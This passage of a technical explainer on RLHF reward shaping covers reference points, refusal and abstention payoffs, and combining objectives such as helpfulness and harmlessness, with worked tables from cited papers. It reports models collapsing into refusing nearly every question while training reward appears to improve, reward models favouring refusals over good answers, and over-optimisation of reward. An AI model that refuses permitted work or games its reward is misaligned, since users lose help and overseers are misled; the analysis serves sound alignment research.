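The method is risky when demonstrations are poor. If the human answer to B scores 0.5, B2 gets a training reward of −0.25 and B1 gets −2.25, although 88% of raters would prefer B1. A real example is the Reddit post about a man with feelings for a friend, where the human summary scored only −1.66. Squared distance would give the PPO policy's summary −20.5 and the starting model's −3.1, so training would favour the starting model's summary, although its raw reward was 6.3 points lower. The log-sigmoid and PAR would still give the PPO summary the higher reward.

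### A reference that is too low or too high

For the log-sigmoid, the position of the reference determines how much the policy learns. The table shows the result of KL-regularised training on prompt B with β = 2.

| Reference, in raw reward | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| −10 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| −0.2, the starting model's mean | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| 1.25, the estimated 85th percentile | 36% | 51% | 13% |
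| 12 | 47% | 43% | 10% |

If the reference is −10, every answer is far above it, so the transformed rewards are all close to zero and the policy learns nothing. If the reference is 12, every answer is on the straight part of the curve, so the result is the same as with raw rewards, and any over-optimisation that the transformation was meant to prevent can return.

A developer can detect both problems by tracking the average of σ(r − r_ref) for each prompt. If it is close to 1 from the start, the reference is too low, and the policy will stay near the starting model even though its raw rewards could still improve. If it stays close to 0, the reference is too high and the log-sigmoid has no effect. An average over the whole dataset can hide both problems, because half the prompts may be near 0 and the other half near 1. If the reference is the 85th percentile, about 15% of the starting model's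 answers to each prompt should score above it.

With PAR, a reference that is too high also stalls training, because the sigmoid is flat at both ends. Fu and colleagues tested a sigmoid three times as steep as PAR's and centred 3 points above the reference. At the start of training, its slope was nearly 700 times smaller than PAR's. The policy improved more slowly at first and over-optimised the reward later.

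In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the best threshold when training rewards must lie between 0 and a cap and β is fixed. They prove that the policy's average true reward is highest when every answer whose true reward is above the threshold gets the cap and every answer below it gets 0. The threshold for each prompt equals the average true reward of the resulting policy, because making an answer more likely raises the average only if the answer is better than average.

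On prompt B, with a cap of 4 and β = 2, the threshold is 1.03. Only B1 passes. Its probability rises to 65%, and the policy's average reward is 1.03, compared with 0.75 when training on raw rewards.

But the policy also moves twice as far from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 0.47 instead of 0.23. Training on raw rewards with β lowered to 1.3 would give an average reward of 1.14 at the same divergence. In general, KL-regularised training on the raw reward gives the highest average reward for a given divergence. The threshold is therefore best only when the cap and β are fixed. The theorem also assumes the reward model's scores are correct, so it doesn't show that a threshold protects against the model's errors.

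In their experiments, Wang, Lin and colleagues replaced the hard threshold with a sigmoid and used the shaped reward to steer language models while they generated text. On one dataset, they compared several rewards using two steering methods, controlled decoding and ARGS. The table gives the average reward.

| Reward used for steering | Controlled decoding | ARGS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3.10 | 3.26 |
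| Raw, capped at a fixed value | 2.96 | 3.29 |
| Sigmoid around the starting model's mean | 3.18 | 3.30 |
| Sigmoid around the computed threshold | 3.37 | 3.40 |

The computed threshold did best with both methods, though the same reward model did the steering and measured the results. The fixed cap applies the same raw cut-off to every prompt, and with controlled decoding it did worse than the raw reward.

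## Deciding when to refuse or abstain

Developers usually say that a language model refuses when it declines a request because answering would do harm, and abstains when it declines because it doesn't know the answer. In both cases, the trained model's behaviour depends on how the reward for declining compares with the reward for answering. Developers can let the reward model score a refusal like any other response, or give every refusal a fixed score. The per-prompt offset cancels when the reward model scores refusals, but with a fixed score it affects how often the model refuses.

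### A scored refusal and a fixed one

Suppose the reward model in the running example gives a refusal a reward of −1 on prompt A and 1.5 on prompt B. The table shows each answer's reward minus the refusal's reward on the same prompt.

| | Raw reward | Lead over the scored refusal | Lead over a refusal fixed at 0 | The same, after adding 10 to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| A2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
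| A3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 12 |
| B2 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 10 |
| B3 | −2 | −3.5 | −2 | 8 |

With the scored refusal, every answer to prompt A beats refusing, but only B1 does for prompt B. Raters would prefer B1 to a refusal 62% of the time and B2 only 18% of the time. Adding 10 to B's scores also raises its refusal score to 11.5, so the gaps between the answers and the refusal don't change. If the refusal is instead fixed at 0, B2 ties with it and B3 scores below it, but adding 10 makes every answer to B look better than refusing.

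The effect on a trained policy can be extreme. Say the starting model refuses prompt B 10% of the time and otherwise answers in the usual proportions. KL-regularised training with β = 2 then gives these refusal rates:

| B's rewards | Refusal scored by the reward model | Refusal fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 subtracted | 17% | 93% |
| Raw | 17% | 9% |
| 10 added | 17% | 0.06% |

With a fixed refusal score, an offset of C lowers the log-odds of refusing by C/β. A weaker KL penalty therefore makes the refusal rate more sensitive to the offset.

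Scoring the refusal works only if raters compared some refusals with answers. Otherwise, the network is extrapolating when it ranks the refusal against the answers.

A fixed score for abstaining is reasonable when the rewards for answers have a known scale, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning for a fixed reward between 0 and 1, which the developer can raise to get more abstention. With an ordinary preference reward, the same fixed value would mean something different on every prompt.

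### The break-even rule

When answers can be checked, it's easy to work out when a model should abstain. Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong answer −c and an abstention a, and let p be the probability that the answer is right:

```
expected payoff of answering  =  p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−c)  =  p(1 + c) − c

answer if   p(1 + c) − c  >  a

that is, if   p  >  (a + c) / (1 + c)
```

With c = 1 and a = 0.4, the model should answer when it has more than a 70% chance of being right.

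The break-even probability is the payoff for abstaining minus the payoff for a wrong answer, divided by the payoff for a correct answer minus the payoff for a wrong one. Adding the same number to all three payoffs or doubling them all doesn't change it. But if abstaining has a fixed score, an offset changes only the payoffs for answering. Adding 10 to those gives 11 for a correct answer, 9 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. The break-even probability falls to −4.3, so the model should answer even when it is certain to be wrong.

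To apply the rule to a preference reward, a developer needs a probability, and so a zero that means something. If zero marks even odds that raters accept an answer, p is σ(R), where R is the centred score. Treating "accepted" as "correct", the rule becomes:

```
answer if   R  >  log( (a + c) / (1 − a) )
```

For the payoffs above, the cut-off is 0.85, before any correction for picking the best of several samples.

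### Announcing the payoffs in the prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told language models the payoffs in the prompt, without training them. They used PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions that includes many obscure facts. The models also had to state their confidence and, when they abstained, give a best guess. The guess shows whether abstaining avoided an error. The full method adds five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

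The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini, with error rates calculated only over the questions it answered. Without any payoffs, confidence request or principles, it answered 96.5% of the questions and got 52.3% of those wrong.

| Correct, wrong, abstain | Break-even | Answered | Error rate | Answered, with principles | Error rate, with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, not stated | 50% if abstaining counts as 0 | 84.8% | 48.6% | | |
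| 1, −1, 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 58.9% | 36.7% |
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 41.8% | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| 1, −1, 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 41.8% | 59.1% | 37.6% |
| 1, −1, 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 40.0% | 60.5% | 37.9% |
| 1, 0, 0.6 | 60% | 73.5% | 43.7% | 62.5% | 38.9% |
| 1, 0, 0.8 | 80% | 73.7% | 43.5% | 67.2% | 41.4% |

Mentioning a reward for abstaining clearly helped, and so did the principles. With payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining, the full method abstained on 64% of the questions that GPT-5 mini would have got wrong and answered 81% of those it would have got right.

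But GPT-5 mini didn't follow the break-even rule. Raising the payoff for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 should have made it answer far fewer questions, but the share it answered barely changed. A model with accurate confidence and a break-even of 70% would get fewer than 30% of its answers wrong. GPT-5 mini got 35.5% wrong even with the principles, and its average payoff was 0.34, less than the 0.4 it would have got by always abstaining.

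The same thing happens with extreme payoffs. Without the principles, a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer raised the break-even to 99.4%, but the model still answered 69% of the questions. When abstaining was worth 40 points and a correct answer 1, the model had no reason to answer, but the reported rates imply that it answered about 43% of the questions.

The last two rows allow a kind of shift test. Doubling the payoffs 1, 0 and 0.6 and subtracting 1 gives 1, −1 and 0.2, so the two schemes call for identical decisions. GPT-5 mini answered about four percentage points more questions under the first. Its answer rates differed by six to eight points between the other equivalent pair, 1, 0, 0.8 and 1, −1, 0.6. The word "penalty", or a negative number, seems by itself to change how often the model answers.

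A developer who wants a particular threshold can apply it outside the model. When Zong and colleagues ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept the top 56.4%, the error rate was 32.3%, lower than the full method's 35.5% at the same coverage. The full method did better on the other two models they tested, by a wide margin on Llama 3 8B.

### Training on the payoffs

Several projects have used payoffs like these as training rewards. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, so the break-even is λ/(1 + λ). It suggests λ = 1 for homework help (break-even 50%) and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis (break-even 99%). *TruthRL* (2025) uses a penalty of 1. It also tested a reward that scored wrong answers and abstentions equally, which makes the break-even 0%, and the model soon almost stopped abstaining.

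In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical questions with four answer options plus "I don't know". They varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen 4B abstained | Qwen 4B answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
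| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% | 27.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% | 10.3% |

The test sets had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough, but the trend is clear. In the first row, where a blind guess among four options breaks even, neither model abstained. Granite's abstention rate rose from 7% to 78% when the reward increased by 0.25. At 0.3 it refused every question, although it had answered 47% of them correctly before training.

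The effect of a reward for abstaining also depends on the starting model. On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it ended up never abstaining. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it to say "I don't know" on problems it got wrong, it abstained 81% of the time after training with the same reward.

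Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a correct payoff rule can teach a model to refuse everything. They write the probability of answering as σ(v), where v starts at v₀. The gradient for one question is:

```
σ′(v) · [ expected gain from answering − β · (v − v₀) ]
```

If answering every question would lose points on average, training pushes v down. Because all the questions share the network's parameters, v also falls on questions the model can answer. As the model stops answering, the factor σ′(v) approaches zero. This factor multiplies the gradients from both the reward and the KL penalty, so nothing brings the model back to answering. Meanwhile, the average training reward rises towards zero, so training appears to be improving the model.

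In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the median probability of answering a set of 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse in all three runs. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap", where early groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model learns to abstain before it finds correct answers.

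Group-based training can also change the payoffs without the developer noticing. If seven of eight responses in a group abstain and one is wrong, with a penalty of 4.5, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the wrong answer −2.65. A penalty of 1 or 100 would give the same result, and a correct answer in its place would get +2.65. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, the break-even confidence moves to 50% whatever the penalty. For a penalty of 4.5, it should be 82%.

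Subtracting only the mean keeps the penalty, but it causes a different problem when no response abstains. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the break-even probability of being correct is τ. If every response in a group is an answer, all the rewards include the same −τ. Subtracting the mean cancels it, so τ doesn't affect what the model learns from that group. Their reinforcement learning runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were inconclusive.

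*TIAR* (2026) objects that a reward of 0 for abstaining fixes the threshold at 50% when a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets −1. It proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on difficulty, based on the loss avoided minus the gain forgone. For a question the model gets right with probability p, that difference is 1 − 2p. Using exactly this difference as the reward would leave the threshold at 50%, because the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1 and the two are equal only at p = 0.5. It would double the gap between the expected rewards for answering and abstaining at every other value of p.

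Che and colleagues recommend training the model without the option to abstain. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer applies the break-even rule only when the model is in use. On the smaller Qwen model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

### "I can't answer that" as the zero of harmlessness

A refusal is an obvious reference point for harmlessness, which can't be judged against a correct answer the way factual questions can. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as this reference, with a log-sigmoid reward that flattens above it. The reward model scores the answer and the refusal on the same prompt, so the offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The training reward is the log-probability that a rater judging harmlessness would prefer the answer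 to the refusal.

If the rewards in the running example measured harmlessness, the result would be:

| | Centred on the refusal | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | −0.01 |
| A3 | 3 | −0.05 |
| The canned refusal, on either prompt | 0 | −0.69 |
| B1 | 0.5 | −0.47 |
| B2 | −1.5 | −1.70 |
| B3 | −3.5 | −3.53 |

Replacing B3 with the canned refusal gains 2.84, while improving on the refusal can gain at most 0.69. On a harmful request, training therefore mostly teaches the policy to respond no worse than a refusal. There is still a small incentive to do better, for example by explaining the refusal or offering safe help.

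The effect on harmless requests depends on how raters judged the responses. Raters who considered only harm should find a recipe for fried rice and a refusal to give one equally harmless. Both then earn −0.69, so the policy gains nothing by answering unless another reward favours helpfulness. If raters preferred real answers whenever neither response was harmful, the refusal scores low, as on prompt A, and any decent answer gets nearly the full reward.

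If training on many harmful prompts where refusals win leads a reward model to score refusals highly everywhere, it will rank a refusal above a good recipe, and the policy will learn to refuse. Moving the reference point can't correct this, because the log-sigmoid keeps the order of the responses. In their experiments combining helpfulness and harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used percentiles of the starting model's rewards as the reference point instead of the canned refusal.

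### Which refusals reward models prefer

The zero also depends on the wording of the refusal. If the reward model scores a curt refusal to prompt B at 1.5 and a refusal with an explanation at 2.5, B1 is above zero when the curt refusal is the reference and below zero when the explained refusal is.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of responding to a questionable request: a direct refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance means giving general information but leaving out usable details, without saying so. Among 480 participants, partial compliance was the best-liked alternative to full compliance and reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a direct refusal.

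Zheng and colleagues then had six reward models, including GPT-4o acting as a judge, score all five kinds of response. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the kinds of refusal. Rankings also differed between models. On requests that looked harmful, two models ranked full compliance first even when the prompt stated a malicious motive, while others ranked it lower.

These rankings are safe to interpret because they compare responses to the same prompt. Changes in the overall level of the scores aren't safe to interpret, because stating a malicious motive changes the prompt and so possibly its offset. Standardising each model's scores with a single mean and standard deviation doesn't remove this change in offset. The change in rankings is more informative. On innocent-looking requests, a malicious motive shifted most models' preference from complying to direct or explained refusals.

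The disagreement with users doesn't prove the reward models wrong. Participants were playing assigned roles and preferred full compliance even when the role was malicious, so their satisfaction is a poor standard for safety. A deliberately vague answer that conceals what it leaves out also arguably deserves a low score for honesty.

### Abstaining when the documents give no answer

Developers can teach a reward model when to prefer abstention by including abstentions in its training comparisons. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) paired each of 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, with ten retrieved passages, which either included the passage with the answer or left it out. Four language models responded, and another labelled the responses.

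The 1,220 preference pairs rank an attempted answer above an abstention when the passages contain the answer, and below it when they don't. The pairs therefore compare abstentions with answers in both situations, which is necessary for scoring refusals.

Response length nearly spoiled the experiment because abstentions are usually shorter than answers, so a model can learn to prefer short responses instead of justified abstentions. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model scored the right response higher after DPO training on different data.

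| Training data | Accuracy on legal pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General pairs about using retrieved documents | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs, rewritten to balance length | 81.8% |
| General pairs and length-balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

The scores in this study are log-probabilities of the response, which are always negative. They work for comparing an answer with an abstention that the model also scores, but an abstention fixed at 0 would always score higher than any answer. Franzone and colleagues tested only these pairwise choices, so it is still unknown whether a language model trained on such rewards would abstain at the right times.

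### Telling a misplaced zero from a wrong ranking

A model that refuses too much or too little may have a reward whose zero is in the wrong place, or a reward that ranks the responses wrongly. Moving the cut-off can correct only the first problem. An experiment by Terven and colleagues illustrates the difference. They had a frozen model answer trivia questions from TriviaQA, and released an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold. The table shows the share of questions answered, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, and the error rate for the pooled answers. The last column shows the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

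| Source of the estimate | Answered | Error rate | Correct scores above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's raw confidence | 71.0% | 35.7% | 78% |
| The same, calibrated on other questions | 20.2% | 23.0% | 78% |
| A separately trained selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | 85% |

Calibration moved the cut-off without changing the ranking, so it reduced errors only by withholding more answers. The selector ranked the answers better, which let the system answer more questions with fewer errors.

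On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector again ranked answers better than the original confidence did. But with a threshold of 65%, 46% of the released answers were wrong, when it should have been less than 35%. The calibration came from TriviaQA and was too optimistic for the new questions, which is a misplaced zero. (Strict grading exaggerated the problem somewhat, since a partial review found 19 correct NQ-Open answers marked as wrong.)

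A developer can check a preference reward by having people judge whether each of several answers to a prompt is better than refusing, then looking for a cut-off on each prompt that separates the answers they accept from those they reject. If people accept only A1 on prompt A, any cut-off between 3 and 4 works. If they accept only B1 and B2 on prompt B, the cut-off has to lie between −2 and 0. Each prompt has a suitable cut-off, but no single number suits both, so the zero is wrong and centring may help. If people instead accept B2 and reject B1, no cut-off works on prompt B, because the reward ranks those two answers in the wrong order.

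| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Refusal rates change when the reward model is retrained, but its accuracy on pairs doesn't | Misplaced zero |
| On some topics all answers pass and on others none do, although people find good and bad answers to both | Misplaced zero |
| A stricter cut-off removes good and bad answers in equal proportion | Wrong ranking |
| On one prompt, a harmful answer scores above the refusal and a good answer below it | Wrong ranking |
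| Refusals follow alarming words instead of the content of the request | Wrong ranking |
| Good answers score well above the refusal, but the policy still refuses | A fault in training |

The last row describes the collapse that Che and colleagues found. Their payoffs were correct and the model could still answer correctly, so recentring the reward would not have helped. You can detect this case by forcing the policy to answer a sample of the requests it refuses and comparing the scores of those answers with the refusal's score.

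## Combining several objectives

Developers often train a separate reward model for each quality they want in a language model, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each reward model has its own zero point and unit. If a developer adds the rewards together, only the units matter. The zero points also matter when a rule depends on whether an answer is good enough on each objective, or on which objective has the lowest score.

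### Weighted sums

The commonest method multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results. Each reward's offset then turns into part of a single offset for the prompt:

```
w₁ · [ r₁(x,y) + C₁(x) ]  +  w₂ · [ r₂(x,y) + C₂(x) ]

  =  w₁ · r₁(x,y) + w₂ · r₂(x,y)  +  [ w₁ · C₁(x) + w₂ · C₂(x) ]
```

The last bracket is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels in best-of-N sampling and in KL-regularised training, but the units don't cancel. Suppose prompt B's usual rewards measure helpfulness, a second reward model scores harmlessness, and both weights are 1.

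| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Sum, after adding 10 to helpfulness | Sum, with harmlessness halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.5 |
| B3 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 10 | −1 |

B2 has the highest sum with or without the extra 10, but B1 does if the harmlessness rewards are half as large. They could be smaller just because the raters judged harmlessness less consistently. Giving each objective a weight of 1 therefore doesn't mean that they matter equally. Even if a reward difference of 1 predicts 73% agreement on both, the developer has to decide whether that difference in harmlessness matters as much as the same difference in helpfulness.

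### Normalising each reward separately

Several recent methods try to handle rewards with different units in group-based training. GRPO, the usual algorithm, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. When there are several rewards, developers normally add them and then normalise the total. *GDPO* (2026) shows that this can give different combinations of rewards the same training signal.

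For example, suppose a group contains two answers, and each can pass or fail two tests. If the first answer fails both tests and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, which normalise to −1 and 1. If the second passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, which also normalise to −1 and 1. *GDPO* instead normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. The second answer now gets 1 for passing one test and 2 for passing both. In the paper's experiments, this method consistently beat ordinary GRPO, which sometimes failed early in training.

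*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) proposes the same order of steps because rewards differ in range and in how soon they stop improving. For example, a reward for correct formatting can reach its maximum early and dominate the total. *LightningRL* (2026) adds a last step that normalises the combined signal over the whole batch, so that adding more objectives doesn't make the updates larger. This step passes the shift test because the offsets have already cancelled, though dividing raw rewards by a batch-wide standard deviation would fail it.

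Separate normalisation puts the rewards in common units, but it also gives every reward the same spread on every prompt, including rewards on which the answers barely differ. The table combines helpfulness on prompt B with a politeness reward.

| | Helpfulness | Politeness | Sum | Helpfulness, normalised | Politeness, normalised | Sum of normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
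| B2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| B3 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |

Raters would find B1 more helpful than B2 88% of the time and B2 more polite only 55% of the time. But after separate normalisation, the politeness difference counts for twice as much as the helpfulness difference, so B2 wins. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) objects that dividing each reward by its own standard deviation changes the weights and can change the ranking.

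*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding rewards before normalising them gives equal training signals to any two answers with the same weighted sum, and that normalising each reward first generally doesn't. It counts this in favour of normalising first, because the training signal keeps more detail about the tradeoff. But if the weights express what the developer wants, two such answers are equally good and should get the same signal. Normalising first is easier to justify for rewards with arbitrary units, such as pass-or-fail tests, than for preference rewards, where it discards a scale that the raters' choices determined.

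Two methods keep the order of the weighted sum and change only the number that every answer's total is divided by. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* sets a minimum for the standard deviation once a model succeeds at nearly everything and its answers differ only in efficiency, so that tiny differences in efficiency don't produce large updates. The minimum is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate at which training switches to improving efficiency, so a p of 0.8 gives 0.4. *CorrGRPO* (2026) replaces the usual standard deviation with one based on the correlations between the rewards, so that a reward with large values can't dominate it.

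Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, keep *GDPO*'s separate normalisation but apply each reward mainly to the tokens it concerns. They find those tokens by measuring how much the model's predictions change when it is given the information that the reward's checker uses.

### Requiring an answer to be good on every objective

A weighted sum allows a very good score on one objective to make up for a bad score on another. Wang and colleagues wanted answers that are good on all objectives, where "good" again means that a rater would prefer the answer to a reference answer. They prove that KL-regularised training aims for this if the reward is the sum of the log-sigmoid rewards for the separate objectives:

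```
u(x,y) = log σ( r₁(x,y) − r₁_ref(x) )  +  log σ( r₂(x,y) − r₂_ref(x) )

       = log [ P(good on objective 1) · P(good on objective 2) ]
```

Their example compares a balanced answer with a lopsided one.

| | Balanced answer | Lopsided answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the first reference | 90% | 45% |
| Chance of beating the second reference | 90% | 99% |
| Sum of centred scores | 4.39 | 4.39 |
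| Chance of beating both | 81% | 44.6% |

The two answers have the same sum of centred scores, so training on that sum leaves their relative probability unchanged. With β = 1, training on the transformed sum multiplies the probability of the balanced answer relative to the other by 81/44.6, or about 1.8.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the judgements on the two objectives are independent for a given prompt and answer. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across different answers. Suppose 70% of raters find an answer good on each of two objectives. Independence implies that 49% find it good on both. But the true figure could be anywhere from 40%, if the two groups of raters overlap as little as possible, to 70%, if they are the same people. Separate reward models can't be used to tell these cases apart, because each is trained on only one objective. The assumption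 also fails if the objectives themselves overlap. For example, adding a reward for non-toxicity to one for harmlessness could count the same objection twice.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness, using both PPO and best-of-N sampling with up to 191 samples. As a baseline, they tried weighted sums of the raw rewards with nine weights and reported the best result. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives.

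The transformed sum won more often with both methods. Its answers had similar scores on the two objectives, while the weighted sum often produced a high score on one and a low score on the other. The advantage appeared in best-of-N sampling and in lightly trained policies, where over-optimisation is limited, so it probably came from how the rewards were combined. The gap grew with heavier training because the raw rewards also led to over-optimisation. But the test favoured the transformed sum, because it required a score above the median on both objectives, and in best-of-N sampling the method used those same medians as its references.

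### A reference point that acts as a weight

Wang and colleagues don't weight the transformed rewards, because the reference points already control the balance between objectives. Lowering the reference for one objective makes that objective easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on the other. In the table, the first reference in their example changes and the second stays fixed.

| First reference | Balanced answer good on both | Lopsided answer good on both | Balanced to lopsided |
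|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lower | 89.5% | 93.3% | 0.96 to 1 |
| Original | 81% | 44.6% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 3 higher | 27.8% | 3.9% | 7.2 to 1 |

If the developer used one fixed reference for all prompts, an arbitrary offset of 3 in the first reward would have the same effect as lowering its reference by 3. The offset would then determine which objective matters on each prompt.

Unlike a fixed weight, a reference has an effect that depends on the answer. The slope of each log-sigmoid is the probability that the reference beats the answer on that objective. For the balanced answer, both slopes are 0.1, so a small improvement on either objective is worth the same. For the lopsided answer, the slopes are 0.55 and 0.01, so a small improvement on the first objective is worth 55 times as much as the same improvement on the second.

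In the best-of-N experiments, equal weights had worked best for the raw rewards, so Wang and colleagues used the starting model's median as the reference for both objectives. In PPO training, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness had worked best, and they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. Both references are lower than the 85th percentile used for helpfulness alone. Two conflicting goals are harder to reach, so training is less likely to stop improving the answers too soon.

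### A limit on average cost

Another approach is to maximise one objective while keeping another within a limit. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues maximise a helpfulness reward r subject to a limit on the harm cost c. They would have liked every answer's cost to be zero or less, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average:

```
maximise     average of r(x,y)
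subject to   average of c(x,y) + d  ≤  0
```

The number d sets the strictness. With d = 3, the average cost must be −3 or less. Training uses the reward r − λ·c, where λ is a multiplier that the algorithm keeps adjusting:

```
log λ_new  =  log λ  +  α · λ · ( average cost + d )
```

Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.04 and d is 3. If the average cost is 2, it is 5 above the limit of −3, and λ rises to 1.22. If the average cost is −5, λ falls to 0.92 and training shifts towards helpfulness.

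For any fixed λ, r − λ·c is a weighted sum, so the offsets cancel. The zero point of the cost affects training only through the updates to λ, which use the average cost and so depend on the average offset, not on how offsets differ between prompts. A developer who limits the average cost therefore needs to fix only the average offset, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same. In Safe RLHF, the safety labels provide that number.

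Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds, with a limit of 0 in the first and −3 in the other two. The share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains correspond to beating the original model about 89% and 80% of the time. The improvements can't all be attributed to the limit, because the researchers also collected new preference data in each round and added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

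Safe RLHF also compares its method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than the paper's method. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the right λ leads to the same best policy, so the multiplier mainly helps by finding a suitable weight during training.

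### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

The average cost can meet the limit even when some answers are dangerous. If nine answers have a cost of −3 and one has a cost of +5, the average is −2.2, which is within a limit of 0. A stricter limit doesn't rule this out. Nine costs of −4 and one of +5 average −3.1, which is within a limit of −3.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". Its method, RePO, replaces each cost c with max(c, 0), so a safe answer counts as zero and can't offset an unsafe one. In the example where the average cost is −2.2, the average rectified cost is 0.5. The penalty keeps growing until the average rectified cost reaches zero or the multiplier reaches a cap.

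In practice, RePO sorts the answers in each batch by the sign of their cost. It trains the model for helpfulness alone on answers with a cost of zero or less, and for helpfulness minus a penalty on the rest. The sorting has to use the original cost, because subtracting PPO's baseline can make an unsafe answer look good relative to worse ones.

Peng and colleagues trained two models with the public reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The cost model scored answers to Safe RLHF's test prompts, while GPT-4 judged answers to a largely different set of prompts. The change in helpfulness is the trained model's average reward minus the starting model's.

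| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
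| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −6.92, but 23% of its answers had a cost above zero. RePO also reached lower average costs, so some of its advantage may come from a stronger push towards safety overall. In a separate test that isolates the effect better, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost did not improve safety further, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

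A limit on each answer requires a correct zero on every prompt. Suppose the nine costs of −3 and the one of +5 belong to ten different prompts, and that five of the −3 costs rise by 4 while the other five costs fall by 4. Five harmless answers now cost +1, the other four cost −7, and the dangerous answer costs +1. The average is still −2.2, so Safe RLHF's multiplier wouldn't change, but RePO would now penalise six answers instead of one, and would penalise the dangerous answer no more than each of the five harmless ones.

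### A limit with a statistical guarantee

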